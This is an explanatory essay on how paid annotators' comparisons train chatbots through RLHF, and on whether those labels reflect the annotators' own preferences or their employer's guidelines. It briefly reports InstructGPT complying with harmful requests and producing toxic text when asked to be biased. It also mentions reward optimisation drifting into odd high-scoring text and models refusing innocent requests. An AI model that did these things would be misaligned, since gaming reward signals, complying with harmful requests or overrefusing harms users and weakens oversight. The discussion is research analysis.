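# Are annotators' labels human preferences? Paid raters, employers' instructions and AI training

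## How paid comparisons train a chatbot, and what is in dispute

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a chatbot by training it on people's judgments of its outputs. In pre-training, the first stage, a language model only learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text, and it tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including abuse. In RLHF, which comes later, people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people would choose.

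Most people who label or compare AI outputs for training do it for pay. These paid workers are usually called annotators, though papers also call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers. The developer is the company or research team that trains the model and decides what the labels are for. Researchers and companies commonly call the annotators' choices "human preferences". Whether that name is accurate depends on how much of a choice comes from the annotator rather than the developer.

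Developers turn to comparisons when nobody can write down a test for a good answer. A program can check the solution to a maths problem, but it cannot settle which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, an example Nathan Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. People can also often pick the better of two answers that they could not have written. Comparisons are therefore often used where no outside fact could show an annotator to be right or wrong, so it matters a good deal whose standard the annotator is applying.

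### From two answers to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from OpenAI's work training a model to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a trip to the beach the next day. One summary, from a model that had only imitated human-written summaries, covers the girl he met a few days ago, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another, from a model already trained on comparisons, covers the first date, the bicycle ride to the beach and his nerves.

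An annotator given a pair like this first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, without seeing the post. The annotator then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Training used only the post, the two summaries and a record of which one the annotator rated better. Together, these make up a preference comparison.

The project released 64,832 of them. To these records the developer fits a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any answer to a request. Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be. The fitting adjusts them until the gaps between scores predict the choices that annotators made, and the rule that links the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale:

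P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, and σ turns the gap, r(A) − r(B), into the probability that annotators choose A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

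For each comparison, the fitting tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model currently scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. In the second case, fitting pulls the two scores back towards each other. Over many similar pairs on which annotators split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap is the same whether about a quarter of the annotators firmly disagree with the rest or all of them waver.

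The formula uses only which answer an annotator chose, not why. Suppose two annotators both pick the summary that mentions the bicycle ride. One enjoys its livelier tone, while the other would rather read the shorter summary but remembers that the instructions put faithfulness to the post above brevity. Their records are identical, so they affect the reward model in the same way. Most information about the strength of a choice is also lost. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let annotators grade how strongly they preferred one answer, then discarded the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

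In the last stage the model writes answers to a stream of requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty:

reward = r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the same model gave to it before this stage began, and β sets how much the difference costs. The penalty keeps the answers close to the kind that annotators saw, where the scores mean something.

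No annotator reads the answers at this stage, although the developer can send a new batch for comparison and repeat the cycle. For the Reddit summaries, the stage ran for a million episodes, and in each one the reward model scored a single summary. Any pattern in the annotators' choices, whatever its source, therefore affects far more answers than the annotators read.

### Who does what

The developer writes guidelines on how to judge an answer. A vendor (a contractor or platform such as Scale AI or Upwork) usually finds the annotators and often manages them. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes how such a purchase goes. Buyer and vendor sign a contract and agree on long instructions full of corner cases, which are normally not published. The labels then arrive in weekly batches. A small contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer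 can expect to throw away a good part of the early batches while the two sides work out what the buyer wants.

Somebody checks the annotators' work. On the summarization project, the researchers did much of this themselves by labeling some of the same pairs, comparing results, discussing disagreements with the annotators and firing the lowest performers.

The person who wrote the request often has no part in judging the answers. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed written instructions, most requests came from OpenAI's customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to infer what the customer had wanted and rank between four and nine answers on that basis (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). The researchers acknowledge that an annotator could misjudge a stranger's intention. Anthropic's annotators,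 by contrast, held their own conversations with the model and chose which reply to continue from, so at least the requests were their own.

The method grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups proposed independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Much of what outsiders know about the annotators' part comes from a few later projects that published their procedures. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave contractors a task description of a sentence or two and had them compare one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to text, using comparisons bought from Scale AI. The Reddit summaries followed in 2020.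 InstructGPT, which used about 40 contractors, and the Anthropic assistant described by Bai and colleagues both date from 2022.

Annotators still do this work in 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The later stages of training, according to the card, aim to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, but that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest ones is unknown, and that many new teams skip human data because of the cost and trouble. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind, and describes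 the use of AI judges, language models that make the comparisons in place of annotators, as a major new trend.

### The dispute

The objection to the name "human preferences" is that the labels record the employer's judgments. A developer wants to apply its own standard to far more answers than its staff can read, so it writes the standard down, hires people, keeps those whose choices match its own and corrects them when their choices differ. If all this works, an annotator's choice is a good prediction of what the developer would have chosen, and the annotator's own taste is a source of error. Similarly, an examiner marks scripts by the exam board's scheme rather than by personal taste.

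OpenAI's papers supply the best evidence for it. In the 2019 project, annotators picked the best of four outputs. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with Scale AI's annotators on only 46% of the Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the earlier project, treated the mismatch as a fault in the labels. They define their goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired labelers because they could do only a limited number of comparisons themselves. To stay on, annotators had to work fast enough and agree with the researchers often enough. Ouyang and colleagues likewise write that InstructGPT is aligned to the researchers' preferences, since the researchers wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions about edge cases.

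But they put the annotators' own preferences on the same list, and the opposing view starts there. Instructions don't settle every case. Those for the Reddit summaries stated that there were no hard rules for trading one quality off against another. InstructGPT's annotators worked from shared instructions, and any two of them chose the same output in about 73% of comparisons. If the instructions had settled every case, that figure should have been much higher. A single annotator usually decided the cases left open, because most comparisons went to only one.

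The 73% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because researchers on the summarization project, who had set the standard, agreed with one another at the same rate. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs in which neither option is clearly better, and that part is little evidence that annotators hold firm views of their own.

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a better example for this side. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did not screen annotators for agreement with Anthropic's researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Such labels are hard to describe as copies of the employer's judgment. Still, the company chose the two words, told annotators that lying isn't helpful, and kept working with those whose conversations were more sophisticated and varied.

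The two influences can be hard to tell apart even when a trained model shows an obvious quirk. The 2019 summarizer copied whole sentences out of the text it was meant to condense. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Their instructions penalized inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying a sentence is a safe way to be accurate. Some annotators may also have checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. The habit could therefore come from the employer's instructions or from the workers' shortcut, and a comparison that records only the winner is consistent with either.

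Part of the dispute is over the term "human preferences." Christiano and colleagues write that a person "preferred" a clip when the person picked it, and they say the same of a program that replaced the contractors in some runs and always picked the clip with the higher true reward. In this technical sense any recorded choice is a preference, so the term can hardly be wrong. In ordinary English a preference belongs to somebody, and "human" doesn't identify whom, since the developer's researchers are human as well as the raters. Ouyang and colleagues are careful to claim alignment only to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

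Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. The answer may well differ between projects. As Coyne reads the published accounts, OpenAI had annotators apply the researchers' judgment to new cases, while Anthropic treated its annotators' choices as evidence about something its researchers had not decided.

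## Deciding what the annotators are being asked for

Whether a label expresses the annotator's own view depends partly on what the developer asked for. Someone might not find a crude joke hateful but still conclude that it breaks a company's rules on hate speech, so their label depends on which question they were asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls these two kinds of request descriptive and prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation asks people what they themselves believe, as a survey does, while prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it.

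Their main example is hate speech, but chatbot comparisons can also be descriptive or prescriptive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about people, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive, which is a descriptive task. The task is prescriptive if a developer asks annotators which answer better fits company policy.

Descriptive labels show how opinion varies. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people who identify as LGBTQ+, and young adults, were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. A developer can train a model on that spread of opinion, or use it to estimate how many users would accept a given decision. But the spread is informative only if the annotators represent some population, which takes dozens or hundreds of people per item. One project Röttger and colleagues cite collected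 toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. Mistakes are also hard to tell from real differences of opinion when no answer counts as correct. And reducing the labels to one verdict per item, as standard methods require, hides the minority views that the labels were collected to find. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has much the same effect.

Prescriptive labels suit a company that has to enforce one policy. Disagreement between annotators is then useful, because it means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, if the company publishes them. But writing guidelines takes knowledge of the subject and the data, and they never cover everything. Annotators need training and time to consult them, and fall back on personal judgment when the guidelines don't cover a case.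 Even explicit guidance doesn't remove every bias. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but didn't eliminate it.

Röttger and colleagues do not think either approach is better. They object to not choosing between them, because the resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard. Two of the 11 abusive-text datasets they reviewed did not clearly fit either approach.

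### What the instructions did to 60 annotators

To illustrate the contrast, the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose these posts because three earlier annotators had split two to one on each of them.

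The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to disregard their own feelings. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as women, or a person for belonging to one.

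Raw agreement can mislead in a task like this, since people who use one label most of the time will often agree by accident. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from 1971, corrects for that:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave a post the same label, averaged over all the posts. Pₑ is the share of pairs that would match if everyone labeled at random while using each label as often as the group did overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

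| Group | Task | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's figures imply a Pₑ of about 0.67. People labeling at random would have agreed about two thirds of the time, and the real annotators covered only a fifth of the distance from there to full agreement. (InstructGPT's annotators also agreed about 73% of the time, but the figures aren't comparable. When people choose between two answers in no particular order, chance agreement is about 50%, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46.)

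Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the large difference between the descriptive and prescriptive groups almost certainly comes from the instructions. The control group's result is more interesting for RLHF. Its members had a rule to apply, but they agreed with one another as little as the people giving opinions did, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. If so, a developer can ask annotators to follow a rule and still collect mostly opinions.

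The experiment's published prompts didn't tell the control group to disregard their feelings, so that instruction may explain some of the gap the researchers attribute to the guidelines. The researchers also chose disputed posts, which gave the guidelines more room to make a difference. Annotators can agree closely on clearly hateful or clearly harmless posts even with minimal guidelines. Finally, kappa measures whether annotators agree with one another, not whether they read the guidelines as the researchers intended, although it seems unlikely that 20 strangers would have converged on a different reading.

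### What the developer wants the judgments for

A developer that asks for annotators' own judgments may want them for different reasons. Coyne distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgment can play. In the extension role, annotators answer as they think the developer would, so the developer's judgment covers more cases than its staff could handle. In the evidence role, they tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what some community thinks, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. In the authority role, annotators have a right to decide, and the developer acts on their answer because of who they are.

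Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any such right. A group might have one if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has in some way consented to be bound by it. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

Extension is close to what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation could serve either evidence about a community's views or authority. Neither term fits evidence about facts well. A pharmacist who checks a dose reports a personal belief, but the developer wants that belief to be correct, and nobody would call it the pharmacist's preference.

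Each role has consequences for how a developer should run the work:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would; drop those who diverge too far | Which output fits company policy | Against the developer's own answers, or by agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict, with disagreement as noise |
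| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Whether the output is true, given what the annotator knows | By agreement among annotators | One verdict is usually defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the output offensive | By neither method | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce the output | By neither method | By whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

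The differences follow from what a disagreement means in each case. If a third of a community finds a joke offensive, an accurate sample of that community should disagree about it, so a developer that rewards agreement will make the sample less accurate. On a factual question, reducing several answers to one verdict can improve accuracy. If three annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 78% of the time.

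Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined. Authority depends on the annotators' independence, and developers who pursue extension remove that independence by hiring for agreement, training people on worked examples and overruling those who deviate. Annotators can't endorse a decision on the public's behalf if the developer has picked and coached them to reach it.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators would have to aim at two standards at once. They don't conflict when the developer's own standard depends on something outside the company. If a developer wants its chatbot to avoid whatever a certain community finds offensive, an annotator who reports that community's view accurately is also doing what the developer wants. The developer should then hire people who know the community, even if they think nothing like its own staff. Evidence and authority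 are the easiest pair to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, can bind people both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

A developer doesn't need to pick one role for everything. Coyne recommends extension for tone, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and authority for whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Many real instructions fit several roles at once. Told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as InstructGPT's annotators were, one person might try to guess company policy while another follows their conscience. Coyne calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and suspects that it partly explains the low agreement in much RLHF work. (A mismatch between the role that a company advertises and the one it sets up is what Coyne calls misattribution.)

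### Changing the instructions and changing the people

Annotators may not have played the role the developer had in mind, and it is often impossible to tell from their labels. Someone following a rule can give the same answer as someone following their own taste, as with the two annotators who picked the bicycle-ride summary for different reasons. If the rule and the taste lead to the same answer on every item, collecting more labels won't show which one the annotators used.

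The problem is general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior can't rule out even the absurd theory that people systematically choose what they want least. Favoring simpler explanations does not fix this.

It would help to know the annotators' reasons, but developers seldom collect them. As *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, annotators in the usual methods don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. Asking for the guideline along with the label is only a partial solution, since an annotator can choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

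A more reliable approach is to change either the instructions or the annotators and see whether the labels change. One test gives the same annotators new instructions. Their labels will change if they are applying a rule, but not if they are expressing their own tastes. The other test gives the same instructions to new annotators. This time, the labels should change if they come from the annotators and stay the same if they come from the instructions.

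Röttger and colleagues ran a version of the test that changes the instructions, using random assignment instead of testing the same people twice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller set of experiments on comparisons. Participants learned how a simple game scores a delivery vehicle's route, then compared pairs of short stretches of driving. One stretch may be better than another because it has earned more points so far, or because it reflects better decisions, such as heading straight for the destination. The researchers trained ten people to judge by points earned and ten by the quality of the decisions, and gave another ten no such training. Each trained group's choices fitted the standard it had learned significantly better than the untrained group's choices did.

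In another version, only the question changed, and nine people answered each wording. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes, rather than "Which path do you prefer?", shifted choices slightly but significantly towards points earned. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

All the participants in a given experiment had learned the same scoring, so their goal stayed the same while their choices changed. This limits what the test can show. Annotators whose labels change with the instructions may still hold firm views that the labels don't record. Developers sometimes change instructions. OpenAI, for example, gave InstructGPT's annotators different priorities for training and for final evaluation.

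Changing the annotators while keeping the instructions the same can change the labels. Röttger and colleagues cite work showing that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But the size of the effect may depend on the instructions. Pairs of annotators in their descriptive group disagreed on a post's label about 26% of the time, compared with about 6% in their prescriptive group. Who the annotators are may therefore matter a lot under one set of guidelines and hardly at all under another.

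Both tests need cases on which the answers could plausibly differ. A study of eight countries, cited by Röttger and colleagues, found wide disagreement about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but people in all eight regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. A post praising mass murder would get the same label from any annotator under almost any guidelines, so it can't be used to find out where labels come from. The new annotators also have to be free to differ, because replacing one group with another that the developer has screened for the same opinions changes little.

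People also don't always agree with themselves. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons in a second session, they picked the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Two people who agree with each other 68% of the time may therefore have the same tastes. Anyone running either test should first measure how often annotators change their labels when nothing else has changed.

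Some labels may not reflect anybody's standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved content that gave no basis for a stable view. In 14 others, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can look balanced or evasive. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. Still, in a second dataset, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on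 harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Consistent disagreement between annotators can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both could be trying to follow the developer's instruction but interpreting it differently. Replacing the annotators would change the labels in this case too, and repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal why, though interviewing the annotators might.

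### When the annotator and the developer disagree

Outsiders can rarely run these tests, because they have no access to the annotators. It is sometimes easier to find out how a developer handles disagreement, since research papers often describe it.

Suppose an annotator marks an answer as harmful and a researcher at the company thinks it is fine. If the annotator has the extension role, the researcher can freely overrule the label, because the aim was to reproduce the researcher's judgment. If the annotator has the evidence role, the researcher should reconsider, because the annotator's judgment was supposed to be informative, though it may still be wrong. If the annotator has the authority role, the researcher has a reason to act on the annotator's judgment even without being persuaded by it.

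A developer may also respond by rewriting the guidelines. The new guidelines may adopt the annotator's reading or rule it out, so a rewrite is only sometimes deference to the annotator. A better test is whose answer stands afterwards. By that measure, the Reddit summarization project was a clear case of extension. Anthropic's 2022 project was more mixed because the company kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne thinks this diluted the annotators' judgment with the researchers' own.

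### Whether a choice made for pay is a preference

Even a label that passes these tests might not be a preference, depending on what the word means. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four main concepts. Preferring one thing to another can mean enjoying it more, as with yellow roses and red ones, or judging it to be better. It can also mean favoring it, as when a hiring policy gives some applicants an advantage, or just choosing it, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad.

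A person can judge one thing better than another by a particular criterion, which is a partial judgment, or by everything they consider relevant, which is a total one. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total. Most RLHF comparisons look partial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them as judgments of how good something is of its kind, such as how well a response follows the instructions. An annotator who makes that judgment is using their own skill and may feel sure of the answer, but that doesn't mean they would rather have the response they rank higher, just as a dog show judge can rank a poodle first and still prefer to have a spaniel at home.

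In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. His definition matches the technical sense in which any recorded choice counts as a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed Samuelson this far. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different.

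Even if choices do reveal preferences, it still matters what those preferences are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on what they want to do with it, such as keep warm or build a shelter. Similarly, an annotator comparing two texts is choosing between submitting A and submitting B, and each may affect their pay, their record or whether they get more work. An annotator who likes B more but expects the reviewer to approve of A has a good reason to submit A and, all things considered, prefers to do so. Their choice reveals that they want to keep the job, but little about which text they like.

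Pay has this effect when money or continued work depends on which answer the annotator picks. Röttger and colleagues paid everyone at least £16 an hour, and an hourly wage gives people no reason to call a post hateful rather than harmless. But annotators on an hourly wage earn as much for careless answers as for considered ones.

Annotators can have other motives too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to instill norms they wanted it to have. Those choices do express something people want, but it concerns the system's future behavior.

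The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were closer to expressing preferences in the ordinary sense, because they chose answers they would like to receive themselves. InstructGPT's annotators had to work out what a customer wanted, so even their sincere choices were partly guesses about someone else's preferences.

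## Reading the instructions

Discretion is the room that guidelines leave for an annotator's personal judgment, and it varies widely between projects. OpenAI's contractors once compared robots by how far a particular joint moved to the right, while ChatGPT's users can press a thumbs-up button without any instructions. When a developer's guidelines are public, a reader can check whether they already determine which of two outputs the annotator should choose. If they do, the label shows only that the annotator understood and followed the guidelines.

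### Which robot moved further right

Christiano and colleagues left their contractors very little to decide. The contractors watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and picked the clip from each pair in which "better things happen". But for each of the eight robot tasks, the researchers told them what counted as better. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to move its "center" (the joint closest to its pointy end) to the right. Moving left was worse than standing still. If two clips were roughly tied on movement, the contractors were supposed to pick the one with the higher center.

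Suppose that in clip A, Hopper lurches 20 centimeters to the right with its center close to the ground, while in clip B it hops neatly in place with its center high. The contractor has to choose A, however much better B looks, because height counts only in a tie. If Hopper moved 18 centimeters to the right in B, most people would call the movement a tie and choose B for its height. If it moved 14 centimeters, the contractor would have to decide whether the clips were still roughly tied, because the guide has no cut-off.

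This small gap has an odd consequence. Imagine a contractor who treats any difference under 10 centimeters as a tie, and who sees these three clips two at a time:

| Clip | Movement to the right | Height of the center |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 cm | 90 cm |
| Q | 18 cm | 80 cm |
| R | 26 cm | 70 cm |

P beats Q and Q beats R, both on height. But R beats P, because a difference of 16 centimeters is too large to be a tie. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, so a reward model with only these to fit could do no better than give all the clips the same score. Someone who applies the guide perfectly can therefore produce labels that look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to personal taste.

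Contractors were also told how to judge Reacher, a robot arm that was supposed to keep one dot close to another. A clip in which the dots were close for a while and then far apart was worse than one in which they stayed a medium distance apart throughout. Contractors could click "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. They had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it. If a clip began after the player had died, they were supposed to treat it as average play.

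Most of these tasks already had a right answer, defined by a scoring formula in the simulator or game. The researchers hid the formula from the learning system to test whether people's comparisons could replace it. To allow for mistakes, they also assumed that contractors answered at random 10% of the time. This approach treated a contractor's departure from the guide as an error.

Enduro, a driving game, shows how completely the developer could control the outcome. The normal instruction was to pass as many cars as possible. In another version, called "even mode", the aim was to stay level with the other cars. A clip in which the player overtakes three cars wins under the normal instruction and loses in even mode, whoever is judging. (The researchers supplied the even-mode comparisons themselves, as they did for a Hopper that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. In those cases the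 "human preferences" were the developer's own.)

The wording of the instructions may also have affected how well the robots learned. In the instructions for a robot called Ant, standing upright took priority over moving to the right. Ant learned better from the contractors' comparisons than from those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score, and the researchers attributed this to the instruction about standing upright. This explanation is tentative because they had only one run with human comparisons.

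Still, the contractors contributed some judgment of their own. Enduro is hard to learn because a player making random moves rarely passes another car. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one, although the guide didn't mention attempts that fell short. A system trained on their choices did better than the same kind of system trained on the game's own score. But the contractors were only judging how to reach a goal that the researchers had set.

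### Helpful, truthful and harmless

A request to a chatbot could be about almost anything, so a developer can't just rank two measurable quantities. For InstructGPT, OpenAI defined three qualities and told annotators how to trade them off. Ouyang and colleagues print a long excerpt from the version of the instructions used in the final evaluations.

A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. That includes answering the question the user meant to ask, not rambling, and not assuming that "football" means American football. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless output doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. The examples settle some cases that the definitions would leave open. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should reject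 the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

For most tasks, annotators were to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. But they were to rank the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Say a user wants a week of cheap dinners. One answer has seven recipes and a shopping list but gets the origin of a dish slightly wrong. Another has two recipes and no mistakes. The longer answer should rank higher. If the user had asked how to fight an eviction, an equally small mistake would have put the longer answer second, because the question calls for legal advice.

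Annotators had to work out for themselves what counted as "much" more helpful or "slightly" less truthful. This rule can also produce a cycle, as Hopper's can. A third answer with a month of recipes and several small errors may be much more helpful than the seven-recipe answer and only slightly less accurate, and so win. But compared with the flawless two-recipe answer, its errors may be too many to count as slight, so it loses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked all the outputs for a request together, so anyone ranking these three would have to choose where to break the rule.

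For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This comes close to asking for the annotator's own preference, though the annotation is otherwise prescriptive. At the end of the excerpt, OpenAI acknowledges that the trade-offs can be hard and tells annotators to use their "best judgment".

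The guidelines left a good deal open, but annotators didn't seem to find them confusing. All 19 who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The agreement rate could still be only 73% because people can understand a task and differ about how bad an error is.

OpenAI sometimes decided that annotators had too much discretion. At first it asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. A separate test of toxic language also had a stricter rule for near-ties. If one output was slightly more plausible but also slightly more toxic, annotators were to rank the less toxic one higher.

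Instructions to annotators can affect how the finished model behaves. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved, even though the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. They suspect that annotators therefore rewarded hedging, and that the reward model learned to do the same. If they are right, the vague answer began with an instruction, but it also depended on annotators treating hedging as humility.

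### When the priorities were reversed

OpenAI told the annotators labeling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was "what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues explain.

An annotator might compare two outputs for a request to write a threatening letter to a neighbor, one a well-written threat and the other a polite refusal. The annotator should normally choose the threat under the training priorities, but the refusal under the priorities for the final evaluations. This switch doesn't require any change in the annotator's own view of threatening letters. Someone who privately disapproved of them throughout would still have had to choose the threat in training.

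The company therefore chose the ordering, and did so for practical reasons. The researchers wanted to put off deciding when a model should refuse, because customers' applications carry different levels of risk and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. InstructGPT followed most instructions, including harmful ones, and Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

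The reversal wasn't an experiment, though, because OpenAI didn't randomly assign annotators to judge the same outputs under each set of priorities. The final evaluations used requests from customers who weren't represented in the training data, and the models had changed by then. The instructions also changed in other ways during the project, as the researchers worked out what they wanted and fixed confusing passages. They write that the exact effect of different instructions on the labels needs more study.

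The priorities may have affected fairly few labels, since they matter only when the three qualities conflict. An employer can therefore control the priorities completely without determining most individual choices. Most kinds of harmful content came up too rarely in customers' requests for the researchers to find significant differences between models, though conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness were probably more common. The paper's best-known result also suggests that the priorities affected few labels. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, even though it had been trained under one ordering of the priorities and they were judging it under the other.

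### Asking about one rule at a time

In the same year, DeepMind tried asking annotators about specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions using Google Search. The researchers broke the general goals of helpful, correct and harmless conversation down into 23 short rules. One prohibited threatening statements, and another ruled out financial advice but allowed general questions about investment.

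Annotators had two main tasks. In adversarial probing, an annotator saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then marked whether it had. In the other task, annotators read an unfinished conversation and picked the best way to continue it. They could decide for themselves what "best" meant. Sometimes they chose the user's next line rather than the chatbot's, because a model wrote both sides.

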